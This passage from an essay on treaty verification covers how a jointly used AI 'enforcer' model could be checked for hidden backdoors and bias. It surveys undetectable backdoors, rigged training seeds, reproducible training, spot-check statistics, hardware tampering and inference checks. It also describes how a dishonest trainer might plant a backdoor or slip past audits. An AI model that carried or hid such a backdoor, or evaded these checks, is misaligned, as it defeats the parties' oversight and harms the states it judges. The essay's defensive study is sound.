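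Whether a backdoor can be protected this way also depends on how it gets into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples cannot give a backdoor this protection. The training has to teach the model to recognise the trigger, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn to recognise it too. Experiments on four language models agreed with the theory.

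Kaneko's result is about identifying a backdoor's trigger, and it does not help anyone notice that a backdoor exists. Before the first suspicious verdict, A would have no examples of the trigger to learn from. The treaty should require the secretariat to keep every input the enforcer receives, so that investigators can examine them after such a verdict.

In the proofs that a hidden bias can survive full inspection, however, the dishonest trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could use random numbers that several parties draw together, and prove that it carried out each training step correctly. This is a strong argument for retraining the enforcer jointly.

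### Weakening a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a user can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the weights. However, Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training.

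This method avoids asking the model the question that might contain the trigger. Suppose a shop's computer is supposed to charge a fixed price per kilogram, and a customer buying 37 kilograms suspects that it overcharges for certain weights. The customer can pick a random number, say 212, ask the price of 249 kilograms and of 212 kilograms, and subtract. Neither question reveals the weight that matters, so a trigger tied to 37 kilograms has no effect.

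This works because the correct prices follow a simple rule. The 2024 proofs also depend on properties of the correct answers, whatever the model does. As far as anyone knows, judgments about treaty compliance follow no such rule. For example, verdicts on random other buildings can't be added up to get a verdict on Party A's weather centre. Some of the enforcer's work does follow simple rules, such as adding up the electricity meter readings from a split training run. Ordinary software could do those sums, and the parties could check its code line by line.

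Another defence is to change the input. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed adding random noise, which can disrupt a trigger made of tiny alterations. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large the alterations are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it. The secretariat could round the electricity figures and put every report into a standard form before the enforcer reads it. This would remove the trigger imagined earlier, two long prime numbers in an appendix.

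A trigger made of ordinary facts, such as a particular combination of building size, chip type and opening date, could survive rounding. Heavier rounding would remove more triggers, but also more of the evidence that distinguishes a training run from a weather forecast. The parties could measure the effect of this loss of evidence by counting how many verdicts on the sealed cases change when the enforcer reads the rounded records.

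## Confirming how a version was trained and which one is running

Party A might search a retrained enforcer for years without finding a well-hidden bias, so it may do better to check how the engineers made the model. If A knows the starting weights, every training example and every random number, and can repeat the training and get exactly the same model, nobody can have secretly added anything during training. A then needs to confirm that this model is the one judging its weather centre.

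### From the recipe to the running model

The parties could proceed as follows:

1. They agree on a recipe: the starting model, the training examples and their order, the code, the settings, and a random seed, the number from which software generates all the random choices in training.
2. They publish a fingerprint of each item, the same kind of short code that protects the sealed test cases.
3. The engineers train the model. At regular intervals they save a copy of the weights, called a **checkpoint**, and publish its fingerprint.
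4. Each party repeats all or part of the training.
5. The parties compare fingerprints. If the last ones match, so do the finished models.
6. The secretariat installs the model.
7. The parties keep checking that the running model is the one they approved.

Researchers have built most of these pieces for commercial use. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that publishes fingerprints of the data, the starting model and the run's settings, along with a seed and a mathematical proof of the training. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) also records the software versions and the type of chip, and ties the signed record to the finished file's fingerprint so that nobody can attach the record to a different model.

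Whoever chooses the seed could try thousands and keep the one that produces the most convenient model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that rigged random numbers can also hide a backdoor. To prevent this, each party could pick a secret number and publish its fingerprint. Once the training data are final, all the parties reveal their numbers, and software combines them into the seed. If even one party is honest, the others can't choose the result.

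### Why identical runs produce different weights

Computers round almost every result, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a calculator keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 to get 100.8, which rounds to 101.

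Different AI chips split long sums among their processing units differently, so the results round slightly differently. These tiny discrepancies grow over thousands of training steps. Two honest parties running the same training on different chips would therefore end up with slightly different weights and completely different fingerprints. They could agree to accept a near match, but a small change to the weights can be enough to insert a backdoor.

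*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to get an exact match. The trainer calculates with more digits than the finished model needs and rounds after each layer of the network. This removes most discrepancies, since they affect only the last digits. But when a result lies almost halfway between two rounded values, one chip may round up and the other down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in these close cases, and the auditor copies the choice.

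The method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for further training of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per training step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

In a method proposed by Srivastava and colleagues, an auditor and a trainer whose results differ compare their checkpoints from halfway through the run. If those match, the results diverged in the second half; otherwise they diverged in the first. Repeating this on ever smaller parts of a run with 1,000 checkpoints isolates one interval after about ten comparisons. A judge then reruns only that interval to see who was wrong. Treaty parties could settle a dispute this way without giving a neutral body a large data centre.

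The record of roundings gives a dishonest trainer a new way to cheat, by entering false choices. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would let the trainer pick only among a few very similar models, not plant a backdoor of its choice, but they leave a full analysis to later work. Given the proofs about tampered random numbers, a suspicious party might want more than this argument.

Two systems from 2026 do without such a record. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) makes every device add numbers in the same order and draw random numbers in the same way. The team published the model's training data, its checkpoints and a fingerprint for every step, so anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer. Training the 1.6-billion-weight model took 29.5 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 chips, and the exact method used about five times as much computing as an ordinary one.

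Gensyn, the company behind the model, calls its library of exact operations proprietary. Treaty parties would have to read all of that code or write their own. If every party repeated the training with the same flawed library, they would all get the same flawed model, and the fingerprints would match.

Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, made the order of addition irrelevant for very short, 4-bit numbers by avoiding rounding within the sums. An ordinary chip often adds the products of such numbers without error, so the software checks which sums are certain to be error-free and recalculates the others exactly. In a 200-step run, a model with 8 billion weights came out identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips. In speed tests with larger inputs, the method made each step 12 to 61 per cent slower.

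That makes exact repetition look practical even for fairly large models. But AMD and NVIDIA are both American companies, and a party that trusts only its own country's chips would want to see the same result on those chips.

### Proof of training data

The parties may also need to check a training run that nobody can repeat exactly. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes **proof of training data**, a procedure by which a trainer convinces a verifier that certain data produced a certain model. The trainer hands over its data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier looks for signs that they don't match.

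One test relies on the fact that a model predicts text better just after training on it. If the trainer says a batch of examples was used between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, the fifth should do unusually well on that batch. In experiments, this pattern broke when researchers joined the start of one run to the end of another or invented the checkpoints in between. Checking 1 per cent of the data takes about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. The verifier can then rerun any suspicious segment and accept it if the result is close enough to the reported one.

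Choi and colleagues also derive the seed from a fingerprint of the data. Changing a single example changes the order of all of them, so a trainer can't easily design fake data to fit a finished model. But they let the trainer add a 32-bit number of its choice, which allows about 4 billion seeds for the same data. Rival states should replace that number with one they draw jointly.

The tests are weakest against the attack A fears most. The memorisation test can't detect secret examples, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. When the researchers slipped a large batch of extra data into one segment, the weights moved unusually far, and repeating the segment exposed the fraud. A few extra examples would probably go unnoticed, and the researchers say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

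It also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model writes some of the data itself during training, so nobody can fix all of it in advance. Exact repetition should still work in principle, because the parties could regenerate the same answers, but the experiments by Srivastava, Donaghy and Rhyner did not test this.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a more recent system that puts the burden on the trainer. Software records every training step in a signed chain, with fingerprints of the data and of a compressed version of the weights, and repeats some steps at random. Training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 19 per cent longer with this system. The fast version depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer and supposedly cannot be altered by the trainer. That protection may be reasonable for a conference paper or a public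 leaderboard, but a national intelligence agency would have the means and the motive to break it.

### How many segments to check

Suppose the engineers divide a training run into 100 segments, and Party A repeats some of them, chosen at random after the engineers have published every fingerprint. If A checks 50 segments and B's engineers altered one, A finds it half the time. If they altered five, all five escape with a probability of

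50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97 × 46/96 ≈ 0.028

so A finds at least one about 97 per cent of the time.

| Segments checked | Chance of catching 1 altered segment | Chance of catching at least 1 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% |
| 50 | 50% | 97% |
| 90 | 90% | more than 99.9% |

Checking half the run would probably catch widespread cheating, but it has only a 50 per cent chance of catching one altered segment. That matters because Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a single altered segment, A would have to repeat 95 of the 100 segments, so it might as well repeat them all.

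The parties can share the work, but it matters who checks which segments. If three parties each draw 50 segments independently, all three will miss a single altered segment one time in eight. But if B is one of the three and altered the segment itself, B will report that everything is fine, and the chance of a miss rises to one in four. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each certify a few steps until they have covered the whole run. Under a treaty, B could then cheat undetected in any segment that only B and its friends had checked, so every segment needs at least one checker who would lose if B cheated.

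If a retraining is short, the parties can avoid these calculations by repeating all of it. OPEN-1B's training took about 81,000 steps over nearly 28 days of computing. At the same pace, a 200-step retraining would take less than two hours on the same chips.

The difference would be larger for a bigger enforcer. Suppose it originally learned from 15 trillion words, and the repair for split training runs uses 20,000 case files of 5,000 words each, 100 million words in total. Training costs are roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the repair costs about 1/150,000 as much as the original training. Even if all 20 parties repeated it at five times the normal cost, the total would be below 0.1 per cent of the original cost. Reinforcement learning would cost more, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

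If the parties replace the enforcer with a new model, each full repetition of its training run costs at least as much as making the model. They would probably have to settle for one full repetition at a shared site, or for spot checks that cover a large share of the run's segments.

Repeating only the retraining also leaves the starting model unexamined. If a company trained that model years earlier without keeping exact records, repeating the retraining cannot show what the company put into it. The retraining also might not remove a backdoor. The parties can avoid this only by training the first enforcer under the same rules, and they would have to decide to do so before anyone had found a fault.

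### A warhead detector that two countries designed together

Repeating the training requires computers that every party trusts. Britain and Norway began work on a similar problem in 2007. They wanted inspectors to be able to confirm that a sealed container held material from a nuclear warhead without learning anything about the warhead's design. Gamma rays from the container would show whether the material was there, but a full measurement would also reveal secrets.

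Specialists from both countries jointly designed a device called an information barrier. It measured the gamma rays, checked them for signs of weapons-grade plutonium, and showed the inspectors only a green or red light. The designers used simple, widely available parts so each side could understand and examine the whole device. They also planned to have several identical copies and choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

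Choosing the copy at random makes tampering risky for the host. Suppose the two sides build ten copies, pick one at random to use and dismantle the rest. If the host has altered one copy, it has only a 10 per cent chance of being used, and otherwise the inspectors get to examine it. If the host has altered all ten, the inspectors have nine chances to notice.

Inspectors could not simply take the used device home, because it might have stored secret measurements, so they could still never rule out that the host had altered it after the random choice. Finding plutonium in a container also does not prove that the container holds a warhead.

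The parties to an enforcer treaty could buy several identical servers and choose among them in the same way. But an AI chip is far harder to examine than a detector built from simple parts. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post about a draft proposal by Naci Cankaya, describes experiments in which researchers hid a flaw in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuit that an inspector could see. The post also notes that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust. Taking servers apart would still expose cruder tampering, such as an extra radio transmitter.

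### Which model is judging the cases

Somebody could still swap the approved model for another after the secretariat has installed it. The parties therefore need fingerprints of its weights, instructions, reference documents and other software. Even the certified, locked models that Maas and Olasunkanmi propose would need a similar check.

The simplest check is to read the fingerprint from the running computer, but a computer under B's control could report the right fingerprint while running the wrong model. Cankaya's proposal doesn't require trusting that computer. A glass splitter on the building's fibre-optic cable, with no electronics that could alter the signal, copies everything that goes in or out. One side's device records a fingerprint of each output. Later that side picks some outputs, and computers in a sealed room run the approved model on the same inputs and send out only a signed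 yes or no on whether the results match.

The post recommends random checks. By the rule of three, 300 checks without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that less than 1 per cent of the outputs are wrong. An enforcer has so few cases that the parties could check every one instead. In the worked example, it judges 20,000 acts a year, or about 55 a day, which the sealed room could rerun.

A substitute model can do harm only by producing a different answer from the approved model's, so if every answer matches, it doesn't matter which model produced it. But the parties would have to make sure that both models receive the same records, or B could alter a case file before it reached either of them.

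A rerun is useful only if an unchanged model gives the same answer to the same input. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four out of 20 repeated answers differed from the first, even with the same model and input. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that NVIDIA chips can reproduce answers exactly, without slowing down, if the software avoids one type of operation and the operator records details such as the chip type, the exact weights and how the chips divided the work. An auditor without the same chip could imitate its rounding in software. *Hawkeye* (2026) does this on ordinary processors for NVIDIA's arithmetic.

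A party could also check an answer without having the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* describes a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. For Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, one computer needed about 5.4 hours to register the model, 13.5 hours to recalculate one answer in a form suitable for the proof, and 21 minutes to make the proof. Checking it took 46 seconds. The proof covered only five of the calculation's 163 parts. If the verifier picks those five at random, a single false part would go undetected 97 per cent of the time. The method is too slow for routine use on models of this size, but it might help to settle a dispute over a single verdict.

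### What is ready, and what needs years of work

Studies of AI verification agree that states could start soon with inspections and methods that rely on people, and that the more technical methods are not yet secure against a determined state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three rely on whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, which need little new technology, although nobody knows how well they would work. The other three use security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around these three until researchers make substantial progress.

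The chip features include **confidential computing**, in which a chip keeps its data encrypted from the computer's owner and signs a statement of which code it is running. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, has used such methods with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to run jointly inspected code on data that each side kept secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers confidential computing good enough for commercial models today but would not rely on it against the United States or China. Srivastava and colleagues note that an attacker who extracts the secret signing key from even one chip can destroy the whole guarantee.

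For the most sensitive secrets, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides guard. Each side would first publish fingerprints of its data, then bring the data to the centre, where jointly inspected code would run the tests and release only the results. This would suit an enforcer well, because the parties could repeat the retraining there without taking home copies of the model, which they could use to practise disguising a training run. They could also bring their sealed cases, which nobody outside would see.

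No such centre exists yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list mutually trusted data centres among the things states must start on early, and they expect most of the methods they review to need years of research. They add that physical access can often replace missing technology. Such access should be easier to arrange for an enforcer, which could run in one building that all the parties may inspect, than for a country's whole AI industry, which occupies many buildings that the country would like to keep closed.

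Some of the engineering has begun. The hardware firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system that reruns a model's calculations on a rack of NVIDIA chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack verification equipment and publish the results, including failures. But *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a review of the options by a group including Chinese and Western researchers, concluded that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries would take more research and testing.

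Scher and Thiergart also discuss a mutually trusted AI evaluator, which could examine secret material from both sides, answer an agreed question and reveal nothing else. It might read all of A's and B's real case files in the neutral data centre and report whether the new enforcer treats A and B differently. Human inspectors could do this too, but they would remember what they had read, whereas operators can erase an AI's memory.

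However, the parties would have to trust the evaluator as much as the enforcer. If B had influenced the evaluator's training, the evaluator could overlook the same bias. The parties could train an evaluator jointly and repeat its training exactly, as with OPEN-1B, but so far that has produced only a small model. A weak evaluator might miss whatever a stronger enforcer hid. Scher and Thiergart say that the idea depends on favourable developments in AI.

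### Whether the cryptography still holds

All of these methods use cryptography, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 could undermine them. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the weaknesses affect "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", the two most common families of older signature schemes. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thinks the smaller elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed, but Hurst finds the public evidence inconclusive.

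The consequences depend on what the parties use the cryptography for:

- **Fingerprints.** These come from hash functions such as SHA-256, which work differently from RSA and elliptic curves. The companies' joint statement does not mention them, so there is no public sign of a problem. If one did appear, parties who all hold the complete files could compare them directly, bit by bit.
- **Signatures.** A broken scheme would let B forge the record that ties a model to its training, or a chip's statement about what it is running. The parties should use the new post-quantum standards, which the findings do not affect. They could also exchange the most important fingerprints on paper.
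- **Mathematical proofs of training or of single answers.** Some of these systems also use elliptic curves, so the parties would have to check each one.

Newer signature schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that greatly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No system in everyday use relied on HAWK. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to switch algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness. An enforcer treaty should therefore name its algorithms in an annex that the parties can change without ratification. The parties should also sign old records again whenever they switch, or someone could later forge records of the enforcer's past.

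### An exact copy of an unfair recipe

A biased model can pass all of these checks. If the agreed training examples carry a bias against A, even one that nobody can see by reading them, every party that repeats the retraining on its own chips will make the same biased model, bit for bit. The fingerprints will still match, and the checks in the sealed room will still confirm each verdict.

An auditor can know every training example without knowing what the model learned from them. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they say an audit tells the auditor with certainty which biases may be present, though they acknowledge that it does not remove them. Baker and colleagues are more careful. They treat verifying a technical rule and determining whether it achieves the policy's purpose as separate problems.

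Exact repetition prevents B's engineers from adding anything after the parties have agreed on the recipe, so A can concentrate on the recipe and on the sealed-case tests of the model it produces. If A still finds a one-sided shift, the cause must be something A could have examined before training began, such as the starting model.
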